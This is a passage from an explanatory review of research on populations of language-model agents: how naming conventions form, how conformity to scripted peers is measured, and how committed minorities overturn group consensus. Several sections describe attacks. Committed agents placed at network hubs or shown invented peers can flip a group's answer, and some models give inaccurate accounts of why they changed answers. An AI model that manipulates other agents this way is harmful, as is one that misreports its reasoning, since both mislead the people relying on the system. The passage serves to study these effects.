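m + w·m(1 − m)(2m − 1).

This is a response curve in which the agent's memory takes the place of the group. Its slope at an even split is 1 + w/2, so any positive w amplifies the majority. If 60% of an agent's memory is "fmhja", the agent says "fmhja" 60% of the time when w = 0. That rises to 72% when w = 2.52, the estimate for the smallest Gemma 4 model, and to 77% when w = 3.44, the estimate for the largest.

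On average, an agent changes the group's mix of labels only if it says a label more often than that label appears in its memory. Suppose a large and a small Gemma agent each have a memory that is 60% their own label. The large agent says its label 17 percentage points more often than that, and the small one 12 points more often. Other agents' memories therefore take in more of the large model's label, which then influences what those agents say.

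Minegishi and colleagues summarise this pull with an energy function borrowed from physics,

E = −½ Σ_k w_k x_k²,

where x_k is the average probability with which the group says label k, and w_k is the assertion strength of the model that brought the label. The group tends to move towards lower energy, like a ball rolling downhill, and full agreement on label k is the bottom of a well with a depth of w_k/2. The strongest model's label has the deepest well. The slope of this landscape gives the motion,

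dx_k/dτ = x_k(w_k x_k − Σ_l w_l x_l²),

with τ measured in memory lifetimes of about 20 rounds, the time an agent needs to replace everything it remembers. Starting from a third each, the three Gemma labels initially change by about +4.3, +1.6 and −5.9 percentage points per lifetime, from the largest model's label to the smallest's. The lead then feeds on itself, because the push on a label grows with its share. If all the models had the same w, the wells would be equally deep and drift would choose. Drift still matters in the mixed groups: the largest Gemma model's label won 78% of trials, not all of them.

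The estimates of w follow model size in all three families with openly available weights:

| Family | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The estimates of w come from the same trials whose winners w is supposed to explain, and the method could not separate large from medium models among those available only through an online service. The energy function also assumes that each label is pushed by the model that introduced it. Once a label spreads, other models amplify it too, and in the 7–9% of trials that the smallest model won, groups often moved uphill in energy. A corrected version that lets each agent push whatever label it is currently using describes those trials better, but it makes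 all the wells equally deep and so no longer predicts a winner. The stronger model's advantage therefore probably comes early, while its agents still hold their own label as the majority. Longer memories should help it keep that majority, and in the Gemma groups the largest model won about 40–50% of trials when agents remembered 6 labels and mostly 70–80% when they remembered 40. Its win rate did not change consistently between groups of 3 and 24 agents, although the crossover suggests it should rise with group size.

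Models also differ in how much weight they give to the most recent label. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, gave Qwen 2.5 models a history with four records of one label followed by a single record of another. The 14-billion-parameter model ranked the newer label first 69% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so 3% of the time. In 72 runs with each model, groups of ten agents always reached full agreement at some point, but the 14B groups later lost it in every run and the 32B groups in only three. In the fits by Minegishi and colleagues, the 14B model also repeated the most recent label more than twice as strongly as the 32B model did.

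Some mixtures of models don't reach a lasting agreement. Saab and Abdallah combined Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes with two agents running on TinyLlama, a very small model, and under random pairing all three runs reached a lasting agreement. When two agents running on Yi-1.5-6B replaced the TinyLlama agents, all three runs reached agreement at some point, but none kept it for the last 20 rounds. Yi agents agree well among themselves, so the problem comes from combining them with other models. In another mixture, which included both TinyLlama and Yi, the groups repeatedly ended with eight agents using "sol" and two using "vel". After seeing a different label from another model, Yi agents adopted it at most 3% of the time, and the other models adopted Yi's labels almost as rarely. Each mixture had only three runs, but the adoption rates are based on roughly a thousand meetings in each direction.

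### How the network changes the result

In the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on different networks. In one, a random network, every agent had exactly four neighbours. In another, about half the agents had four or five neighbours, while a few hubs had dozens. The same word won most runs on every network in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, not counting the two word pairs on which Llama groups can remain mixed.

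The two exceptions both involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, groups of 1,000 settled on "she" over "he" in 95% of runs, and larger groups did so in every run. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. The pair "tall/short" reversed in a similar way. The reversal became more reliable as the groups grew, so chance cannot be the cause. Agents with few neighbours meet the same partners repeatedly, so they probably build up different histories, and GPT-4o's preference depends on the history.

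Llama groups on sparse networks also needed repeated meetings between the same agents to agree on "young" or "old". When the researchers kept four neighbours per agent but reshuffled them before every interaction, no run reached consensus.

The network matters again once a group has agreed. Passaro and colleagues started groups of 10,000 in full agreement on one word and added a committed minority, agents that always say the other word. They then looked for the smallest minority that would convert the group in at least half of the runs. The medians across models and word pairs depended heavily on where its members sat:

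| Position of the committed agents | Network with hubs | Network with few highly connected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

An attacker who controls the hubs thus needs about a sixth as many agents as one who places them at random. Results vary widely around the medians, and the average for hubs is 9%, so some conventions are much harder to overturn. By contrast, Llama groups that started in agreement on "her" or "short" abandoned the word even with no committed agents.

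A test in which everyone can meet everyone may overstate or understate how robust a convention is, depending on the model. To overturn the words that Phi-4 groups favour, randomly placed agents had to make up 29% of a fully connected group, but only 13% of a group in which each agent had four neighbours. For GPT-4o the figures were 17% and 12%. For Llama the share rose from 24% to 31%.

### Several local conventions, or none

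A network with tight clusters can preserve several conventions at once. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on eight networks. Every agent had three neighbours, so the networks differed only in how the links were arranged. Four networks had short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four had longer paths and, in most cases, tight neighbourhoods joined by a few bridges. The agents chose among ten letters, received points for matching and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Each combination of network and memory length had 18 runs of 1,600 interactions, for 432 runs in total.

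The clustered networks ended with more surviving letters at every memory length, even though about nine in ten of their late interactions were matches. Agents that mostly meet their own neighbours can succeed almost every time while the group remains divided. The agents linking different clusters did worst because they encountered different letters from each side.

Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network. Raising it from 2 to 10 interactions cut the time to reach a steady state from 926 interactions to 190 in the clustered networks, but increased it from 419 to 615 in the other networks. The clustered groups with long memories were fast because each neighbourhood quickly settled on its own letter.

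These results seem to conflict with those of Passaro and colleagues, whose groups nearly always reached one convention even with four neighbours per agent. But their agents were connected in random networks, which have few tight clusters, and chose between two words instead of ten. They also had up to 100,000 rounds, compared with the equivalent of 100 in the smaller study, where some local conventions might have merged with more time.

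In many systems, a program decides which agents talk to each other, and the rule it follows can create the clusters. Saab and Abdallah paired ten agents from four models, all choosing among ten labels, under several such rules. Their similarity rule allowed two agents to meet only if their probabilities for the labels had been close in the round before. This left some agents without a partner, so the researchers also ran controls that changed who met whom while keeping the number of meetings the same. Among agents that remembered earlier interactions, the results were:

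| How the program paired the agents | Runs that ended in full agreement |
|---|---|
| Only similar agents | 21 of 126 |
| The same participants, re-paired at random | 31 of 126 |
| The same number of pairs, with random participants | 78 of 126 |
| Everyone paired, with partners as similar as possible | 0 of 18 |
| Agents whose last labels differed, then the rest at random | 14 of 18 |

Keeping similar agents together prevented agreement even when every agent took part. Leaving out the same agents round after round also made agreement rarer. No rule produced agreement when agents had no memory of earlier interactions.

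Pairing dissimilar agents helps a group agree, but on questions with a right answer it does not make the agreed answer more likely to be correct. Saab and Abdallah gave groups of six Qwen 2.5 7B agents 100 difficult multiple-choice questions and let them see only each other's answers. Under the similarity rule, all six agents ended on the correct answer in 8% of runs and on the same wrong answer in 18%. Random pairing raised these figures to 14% and 28%, while the share of individual answers that were correct stayed at about a third.

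## When does a model give up its own answer to agree with others?

If a group agrees on a wrong answer even though some members started with the right one, those members must have abandoned the right answer. This step is hard to isolate in a live group because each agent sees different messages, and its peers are changing their answers too. Researchers therefore test one model at a time and write the peers' answers themselves, a design they took from Asch's conformity experiments.

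### Asch's experiment

Asch seated one real participant with seven to nine confederates who secretly worked for him. Everyone looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines was the same length. On some trials the confederates, who answered first, all named the same wrong line. Participants agreed with them on about 32% of these trials, as Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) recount in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. When one confederate gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

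People judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, yet 76% of participants conformed at least once, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about 68% of the answers under pressure were independent and that some people never conformed, although the result is often presented as a story about human weakness. The effect has held up well. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023), a replication with 210 people in Bern, found an error rate of 33%, and still 25% when correct answers earned money.

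In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational influence, in which a person conforms because they treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, in which they conform to be accepted or to avoid conflict. Both can produce the same answer, so a conformity rate alone doesn't show which one caused people to conform.

### The test adapted to models

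In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first asked a model each question without showing it any other answers. For factual questions, they kept only those it got right, then asked again after up to nine scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. One model correctly named Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge, then switched to King's College after the others gave that answer. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B barely fell when the participants gave different wrong answers, so their agreement was what swayed the model.

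An early benchmark, BenchForm, added a history between the model and its peers. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) introduced it in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, with 3,299 multiple-choice questions, 11 models and six scripted peers. It has five protocols:

- Raw: the model answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: all the peers give the right answer first.
- Wrong Guidance: all the peers give the same wrong answer first.
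- Trust: the peers are right in earlier rounds and wrong in the last one.
- Doubt: the peers are wrong in earlier rounds and right in the last one.

Nobody tells the model which earlier answers were right. For the last three protocols, the "conformity rate" is the share of questions that a model answers correctly alone and incorrectly under the protocol. Llama3-70B's rate was 14.7% under Wrong Guidance and 44.4% under Trust, so the peers' later mistake influenced it much more when they had a good record.

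Under Doubt, Llama3-70B's rate of giving up right answers fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the researchers cut the majority from six peers to three. The majority is right in the last round of Doubt, so a model that gives up its right answer is moving away from the majority. The fall shows that Llama3-70B rejected correct peers less often when fewer of them had been wrong before. This differs from Asch's similar-looking finding that a divided group has less power.

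Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain answers they had changed, either to match the peers or under one of the misleading protocols. Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether its peers influenced it.

### Difficulty and size

Models conform most on questions that are hard for them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between Llama 3 8B's accuracy in a subject and its conformity there. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, averaged results from 23 open models and found a correlation of −0.92. In their tests, when four peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers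 on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA (hard science questions) and 71.0% on SimpleQA (short factual questions with no answer options).

Some of these switches involve lucky guesses, since a model that picked the right option by chance has no grounds for keeping it. To reduce this effect, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that a model had kept when a single peer gave a wrong one. Models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA when four peers were wrong.

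The evidence on whether larger models conform less is mixed. In BenchForm, the share of correct answers that the model kept under both Trust and Doubt rose from 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 to 57.6% for the 72-billion version. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between conformity and the number of parameters a model uses at a time, but they found that more accurate models conformed less. Larger models may conform less because they can solve more of the questions, which would explain both results. Soffer and colleagues reach this conclusion from 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, but that is too few models to rule out a separate effect of size.

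A competent model can resist wrong peers on some tasks and give in on others, because knowing many facts does not help it check a particular one. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat resisted wrong peers better than any other model on both multiple-choice sets, but it gave up 63.0% of its correct answers on SimpleQA.

Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced conformity sharply in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, which already conformed little. Anagnou and Salge take this as a sign that models learn to conform from their pretraining text.

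Studies disagree on whether a confident tone makes peers more influential. Zhu and colleagues found that it did in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hussain and Nielbo tested larger models and found that peers who claimed certainty overturned 18.6% of correct MMLU answers, compared with 22.8% for peers who only stated their answer. Peers who added a one-line reason overturned slightly more, 24.9%.

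### Allies and group labels

Soffer and colleagues gave their 12 models nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line test, with the lines drawn in equals signs. When a model had solved a question alone, they asked it again in a fresh prompt that listed the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This is well below the 32% Asch found in people, but the comparison is loose because the models' tasks ranged from easy science questions to multi-step deduction.

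Replacing one wrong peer with a correct one, an ally, did not reduce conformity on average (the rate was 14.1%), but the effect varied with model size. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less with one ally, and almost never with four. Five of the smaller models conformed more with one ally than with none, and the smaller models mostly kept following the wrong answer until it was close to being outnumbered, as if they were counting votes. In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter was enough to make participants conform much less.

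Hussain and Nielbo found a larger benefit, with one correct dissenter lowering conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. Their models all had at least 14 billion parameters and faced fewer peers, which may explain the difference. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer had little effect, although Zhu and colleagues had recommended adding one as a remedy. Whether the dissenter is correct seems to matter more than whether the dissenter breaks unanimity.

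Soffer and colleagues also told the model which group it and its peers belonged to. The groups were either arbitrary (Blue and Green), AI systems and humans, or different model families. Averaged over the three kinds of label, the models adopted the wrong answer at these rates:

| Group of the wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
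| The other | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Models were more likely to follow their own group's mistake when an outsider gave correct information. Arbitrary colour labels increased resistance to outsiders the most, and models conformed to a majority from the other colour only 4.2% of the time. But they conformed to human majorities 11.8% of the time, which was not clearly different from the rate without labels.

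Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering halved conformity when peers had no labels, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group membership. Because the majority was always wrong, these experiments cannot show whether the models became better at judging peers or merely less likely to change their answers.

### Comparing whole distributions

If a model answers each question only once, researchers cannot tell whether its peers changed a strong preference or a weak one. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) therefore asked the same question many times. Six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, filled a blank in each of ten sentences 100 times. The researchers then gave each model a choice between its favourite word, a rival word and two filler options.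 The model chose 100 times alone and 100 times after 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants had all picked whichever of the two main words it chose less often.

The effect of peers depended on how plausible the rival word was. When the rival was a word the model often wrote by itself, ten peers choosing it raised its share of the model's answers by 49 percentage points on average. When the model had never written the rival, the rise was 30 points if its meaning was close to that of the model's favourite word, 24 points if it was partly similar and zero if it was very different. A single peer raised the share of a word the model often wrote by 22 points, and going from five peers to ten made little difference.

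All six frontier models conformed, but to different degrees. When ten peers gave a rival answer that the model already used, agreement with the peers rose by 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Many of these changes were not mistakes, since more than one word can suit a blank. The pattern helps explain why difficulty matters. On a hard question, a model may have several answers it could plausibly give, so peers can shift it more easily. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

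### Conformity without a right answer

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether a banana or an apple should decorate a room. This question has no right answer, so other people's preferences could not be evidence of one. The prompt gave the model a private preference and said that the people it had asked preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot carried their name than when it was secret. Five conformed more when the prompt said that the vote would affect a later performance evaluation. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the evaluation.

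Bito and colleagues also found that five models conformed more when the peers had seen the room and knew its colours and lighting, a form of informational influence. The experiment shows that descriptions of social consequences change a model's vote, but not what would happen if the consequences were real. Anagnou and Salge argue that a test of social norms needs other agents that can reward or punish disagreement.

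A model's competence does not reliably predict how much it conforms in social situations. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity of 79% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 92% for the less capable Llama 3.3 70B and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model tested. Accuracy helps a model on an exam because it can check its peers' answer against its own knowledge, but it has much less to check against when the question is about taste or manners.

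### Resistance and receptivity

Most of these experiments measure only the harm of agreeing with others, because the peers are always wrong. Hussain and Nielbo also measured the benefit, by separating resistance from receptivity. Resistance is the share of a model's correct answers that it keeps when its peers unanimously give a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when its peers unanimously give the right one. A model that ignored its peers would have perfect resistance but zero receptivity, so it could never learn from them.

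Across the 23 models, average resistance was 74.9% on MMLU, 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA, while receptivity rose from 59.6% to 70.0% to 94.3%. Deferring more is reasonable when an agent has less evidence of its own, provided its peers are reliable.

Several remedies for conformity had looked successful because researchers had tested them mainly against wrong peers. Hussain and Nielbo tested four of them, and a fifth of their own, on both measures. The changes on MMLU, in percentage points, were:

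| Change to the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Add a peer with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Summarise the peers' answers instead of repeating them | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Tell the model to be an independent thinker | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Tell the model to reconsider on the merits | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Tell the model to double-check its answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |

Each remedy made models more resistant to incorrect groups but less receptive to correct ones. When resistance was plotted against receptivity, the results fell close to a straight line on all three datasets. A prompt can instruct a model to trust its own answer more, but it gives the model no new way to judge whether the group is right.

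Written reasoning can give a model a way to check its peers' answers. In the MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, it had no clear effect on either. On GPQA and SimpleQA it raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other remedies did. GPQA questions can also be worked out, but these models averaged only 36.9% on them, and a model can't check its peers' answers against a faulty derivation. The division into subjects deserves some caution because the researchers made it after seeing the overall pattern, though an independent rater classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

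*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against six peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided, but 62.9% when the peers all agreed on a wrong answer. Peers who all agreed on the right answer had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

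The comparison with the divided group exaggerates the difference between harm and correction. In that group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the group already favoured the right answer. That lowers the starting rate for harm and raises it for correction. The final rates are much closer together, at 62.9% for harm and 51.5% for correction. In Hussain and Nielbo's larger models, correction was more common than harm on every dataset. On MMLU, right peers corrected 59.6% of wrong answers, and wrong peers overturned 22.8% of right ones, so it is doubtful that models in general are easier to mislead than to correct. Qu and colleagues do confirm the trade-off, since both written reasoning and a request to reflect made their models less willing to accept correct answers.

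### When switching pays

Suppose an agent answers 70% of questions correctly on its own, and its peers always agree with one another. When they disagree with the agent, it switches to their answer 40% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose also that the peers are right equally often on the questions the agent gets right alone and on those it gets wrong.

If an agent gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and its peers are right 90% of the time, the peers have the right answer to 270 of the 300 questions the agent missed. If the agent switches to their answer in 40% of disagreements, it corrects 108 of those mistakes. The peers are wrong on 70 of the 700 questions the agent got right, and switching spoils 28 of those answers. The agent's score rises from 700 to 780. If the peers are right only half the time, switching at the same rate corrects 60 answers and spoils 140, and the score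 falls to 620.

In general, if the agent is right with probability a, the peers with probability q, and the agent switches with probability s, its accuracy changes by

s(1 − a)q − sa(1 − q) = s(q − a).

An agent that cannot tell good peers from bad ones gains from switching to its peers' answers only if they are right more often than it is. The more willing it is to switch, the more it gains or loses.

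Real models are somewhat selective. The second row below uses rounded figures from Hussain and Nielbo's MMLU tests, 75% resistance and 60% receptivity. The third row adjusts these to 83% and 45% to account for the instruction to double-check. In both rows, the agent is assumed to still start at 70%.

| Final accuracy if peers are right: | 90% of the time | 70% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches 40% of the time regardless | 78% | 70% | 62% | 54% |
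| Typical model | 84% | 77% | 70% | 63% |
| Typical model told to double-check | 81% | 76% | 71% | 66% |

The selective model benefits even from peers that are less accurate than itself, as long as they are right at least about 49% of the time. Telling it to double-check raises its accuracy when the peers are right less than about 55% of the time and lowers it when they are right more often. A developer who doesn't know how reliable the peers will be can't tell from the conformity rate alone whether lowering that rate would make the agent more accurate.

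## Can a committed minority move a whole group, and does the group move back?

Members of a committed minority in a live group never change their answers, like the scripted peers in conformity tests. Because these members influence others without being influenced themselves, even a few can matter. Researchers have looked for the smallest minority that can overturn an established convention.

### People and simple agents

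In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) studied a naming game with two words, A and B. At the start, ordinary agents know only B, and a committed fraction p of the group always says A. Under the classical rules, an ordinary agent that hears A adds it to B, then keeps only the word it hears next. When the minority is small, that word is usually B, so few conversions last.

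In a very large group, the threshold is p ≈ 9.8%. With a minority just below that size, about 65% of the group still knows only B in the long run, but with a minority just above it, everyone ends up using A.

In a finite group the minority always wins eventually, because agreement on A is the only state that the group cannot leave. The time this takes grows logarithmically with the group's size above the threshold and exponentially below it. Below the threshold, a large group therefore keeps its convention for practical purposes, while a small one may lose it by chance.

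Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for a threshold in human groups in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30 and paired them at random to name a pictured face. Each player gained 10 cents for a match and lost 10 cents for a mismatch. Once a group had settled on a name, participants working with the researchers began entering a different name.

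In five groups, fewer than 25% of the members were confederates. Some people tried the new name, but on average only 6% of the ordinary members were using it at the end. In the other five groups, 25% to 31% of the members were confederates, and most ordinary members switched to the new name. One successful minority had only one more member than the unsuccessful minority it was paired with. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, so the threshold in this experiment was probably between 21% and 25%.

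Memory probably explains much of the difference from Xie's result. Xie's agents can switch after hearing the new word twice in a row. Centola and colleagues modelled people as using whichever name they had heard most often in their last M interactions. With M = 12, the model predicted about 80% of people's choices and gave a threshold of about 24%.

A longer memory makes an agent less sensitive to a chance run of the new name. If 20% of the names an agent hears are the new one, it will make up most of the last three about 10% of the time, but most of the last eleven only about 1% of the time. In the model, the threshold rises to about 40% when agents remember 100 interactions.

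Incentives also change how large the committed minority must be. If both names earn the same reward, an agent does better to switch once the new name makes up more than half of its memory. If the new name earns twice as much, more than a third is enough, and the minority needed in the model falls below 10% of the group. If the old name earns twice as much, the new one must make up more than two-thirds, though a large enough minority can still change the group's convention.

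### Committed minorities of language models

In the 2025 study that showed conventions forming spontaneously, Ashery and colleagues tested whether a minority could overturn an established one. They filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one letter, either Q or M, and had some agents always choose the other letter. For most models, they counted a minority as successful if, within 30 rounds, 95% of recent interactions ended in a match. Smaller minorities left the group in a mixed state, with the committed agents still using their own letter.

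M was the letter that groups tended to reach when they started with empty memories. The supplement to the preprint by Ashery and colleagues gives the number of committed agents needed to displace each letter:

| Model | Group size | To displace M | To displace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
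| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold depends on which convention the minority tries to replace. Llama 3.1 groups, which abandon Q by themselves, gave up M only when 10 of 24 agents were committed to Q. Claude's threshold was the same for both letters, which is consistent with how weak the evidence was that its groups preferred either one. Llama 2 groups gave up M only when a majority of agents were committed to Q.

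The figures for Llama 3 are not fully comparable with the others. Its agents remembered three interactions instead of five, which may have made them easier to tip, and each condition had only three runs instead of ten. The 30-round limit could also inflate the measured thresholds of models that change slowly.

A convention that looks stable when nobody challenges it may still be easy to overturn. Llama 3 groups hardly deviated from their convention when left alone, but a single committed agent disrupted them much more than it disrupted Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on the letter M. Llama 3.1 agents tried the other letter more often, even without any committed agents, yet their groups returned to M.

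The threshold still depends on the convention in the fully connected groups of 10,000 agents that Passaro and colleagues simulated. For Llama 3.1, the median threshold was 24% against the word the group favoured and 0.2% against the other word. The corresponding figures were 44% and 23% for QwQ-32B, and they were closer for Phi-4, at 29% and 26%. Language models therefore have no single threshold, and a test with one pair of words can be badly misleading about another pair.

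### When a group can stay stuck

A minority's effect lasts only if the group can hold its new position after the minority leaves. De Marzo and colleagues worked out when a group can do this, using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The models ranged from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to the commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Most of the pairs were political, such as "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", but a few were trivial, such as "pizza" against "pasta".

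In groups of 50, the researchers measured how often an agent chose the first opinion at different levels of support, and for almost all models and pairs the results fitted

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

As before, m is the lead of the first opinion, β is the pull of the majority, and h is the agent's own leaning. If β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent facing an even split chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. A 55–45 majority for the second opinion (m = −0.1) exactly cancels this leaning, so the agent is equally likely to choose either.

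If agents choose the first opinion with probability P, its expected lead among their choices is 2P − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. A large group therefore stops changing when

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, this equation has three solutions. Support for the first opinion, which the group's members lean towards, is 98.6% in one, 3.5% in another and about 40% in the third. The first two solutions are stable. A group that starts with more than about 40% support moves towards the 98.6% solution, and a group that starts with less moves towards the 3.5% solution. With h = 0.3, only the solution with high support remains.

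The table shows what the formula predicts if 5% of a large group initially hold the favoured opinion and, for simplicity, everyone chooses again at once in each round:

| Expected share holding the favoured opinion | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning h = 0.1 | 5% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Leaning h = 0.3 | 5% | 8% | 16% | 37% | 98% |

The group with the weaker leaning does not recover, while the group with the stronger leaning recovers slowly at first because most of its agents still see an overwhelming majority against their leaning.

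The boundary between these cases follows from the shape of the curve. As h grows, the stuck state and the dividing line move closer together, and at the boundary they merge. At that point, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the straight line m, so the two have the same slope. The line has a slope of 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), which equals β(1 − m²) where the two meet. This gives

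β(1 − m²) = 1, so m = −√(1 − 1/β).

The minus sign applies because the group is on the side it leans against. Rearranging the original equation gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Substituting the value of m gives the largest leaning at which a group can stay stuck:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β.

At β = 2 this is about 0.27, which lies between the two leanings in the table. It is about 0.14 at β = 1.5 and about 0.43 at β = 3, so a stronger majority pull can keep a group stuck against a stronger leaning. If β is 1 or less, a group cannot get stuck. A small group that is stuck can escape by chance, so the stuck state lasts a long time but is not permanent.

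Gemma 3 27B groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, Gemini groups on about 60% and GPT-5 mini groups on about 30%. Gemma groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" settled on self-identification. When only a tenth of the agents started with self-identification, almost every group settled on biological sex classification. Gemma groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always moved to renewable energy. Llama 3.1 8B groups always recovered on the gender question too, so whether a group can get stuck depends on the model as well as the opinion pair.

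The researchers tested the boundary with 20 opinion pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion the model disfavored. The groups mostly kept that opinion when the formula predicted they could and returned to the favored one when it predicted they could not.

This is a good test of the formula, but the agents' situation was so simple that the formula was likely to succeed. The agents had no memory, saw everyone's current opinion, chose between two options and exchanged no arguments. They also ran with extended reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. They had little to respond to except the size of the majority, so a formula that fitted individual choices would probably predict the group's behavior too.

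The prompt also affects which groups can get stuck. Five introductions to the list of opinions all produced curves of the same shape, but they changed β and h enough to move some opinion pairs across the boundary. Larger groups may be more likely to get stuck. In tests of three models with 20 to 500 agents, β stayed about the same or rose with group size, while the leaning tended to weaken. This pattern may not hold for all models, because the earlier study by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that most models followed the majority less in larger groups.

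### Do groups return when the minority leaves?

De Marzo and colleagues added committed agents, which never changed their opinion, to groups of ordinary agents and later removed them. In one experiment, 35 committed agents joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents that supported gender self-identification. The ordinary agents switched to supporting biological sex classification and kept that position after the committed agents were removed. In another, 225 committed agents caused 50 ordinary ones to stop supporting renewable energy, but the ordinary agents returned to their original position after the committed agents were removed.

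The 35 agents made up 41% of the whole group, so the experiment is better evidence that a change can last than that a small minority can cause it. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% can be enough for some opinion pairs, but their threshold z is the ratio of committed agents to ordinary agents. The equivalent share of the whole group, which is comparable to the percentages in the naming game, is z/(1 + z).

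To calculate the threshold, they assume that ordinary agents respond to the lead among everyone they see:

m_total = (m + zs)/(1 + z),

where m is the lead among ordinary agents and s is +1 or −1, depending on which opinion the committed agents support. Ordinary agents settle where m = tanh[β(m_total + h)], and the group tips when its current position is no longer a solution. For β = 2, these equations give the following numbers for 50 ordinary agents:

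| Leaning | What the committed agents try to do | Number needed | Share of everyone | After they leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.1 | Move the group against its leaning | 15 | about 22% | The group stays |
| h = 0.1 | Move it back again | 6 | about 10% | The group stays |
| h = 0.3 | Move the group against its leaning | 27 | about 35% | The group returns |

A group with a weak leaning does not recover by itself, but it takes fewer agents to bring it back than to push it away. The equations are the same whether the committed agents are right or wrong.

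Physicists use the term hysteresis when a group's present state depends on its past as well as on current conditions. To measure it, the researchers began with 30 committed agents on one side, gradually reduced their number to zero, built up to 30 on the other side and then reversed the process. With the same number of committed agents, the ordinary agents could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been stronger before. The earlier pressure affected them only through the opinions they already held.

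The thresholds in these sweeps were close to the predicted ones on average. But after each change, the researchers allowed only 50 individual updates, about one per ordinary agent, before measuring the result. A group that was still changing would seem to have resisted, which could make the hysteresis look stronger than it is. The experiment with 35 agents is clearer evidence of hysteresis, because the group kept its new opinion after those agents had left.

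Ordinary agents respond to the majority they see, which may differ from the real one. A minority that posts more often, or that a platform shows to more users, can therefore have as much influence as a larger group. An attacker could even show a single agent a list of invented peers.

### More options, longer discussions and degrees of belief

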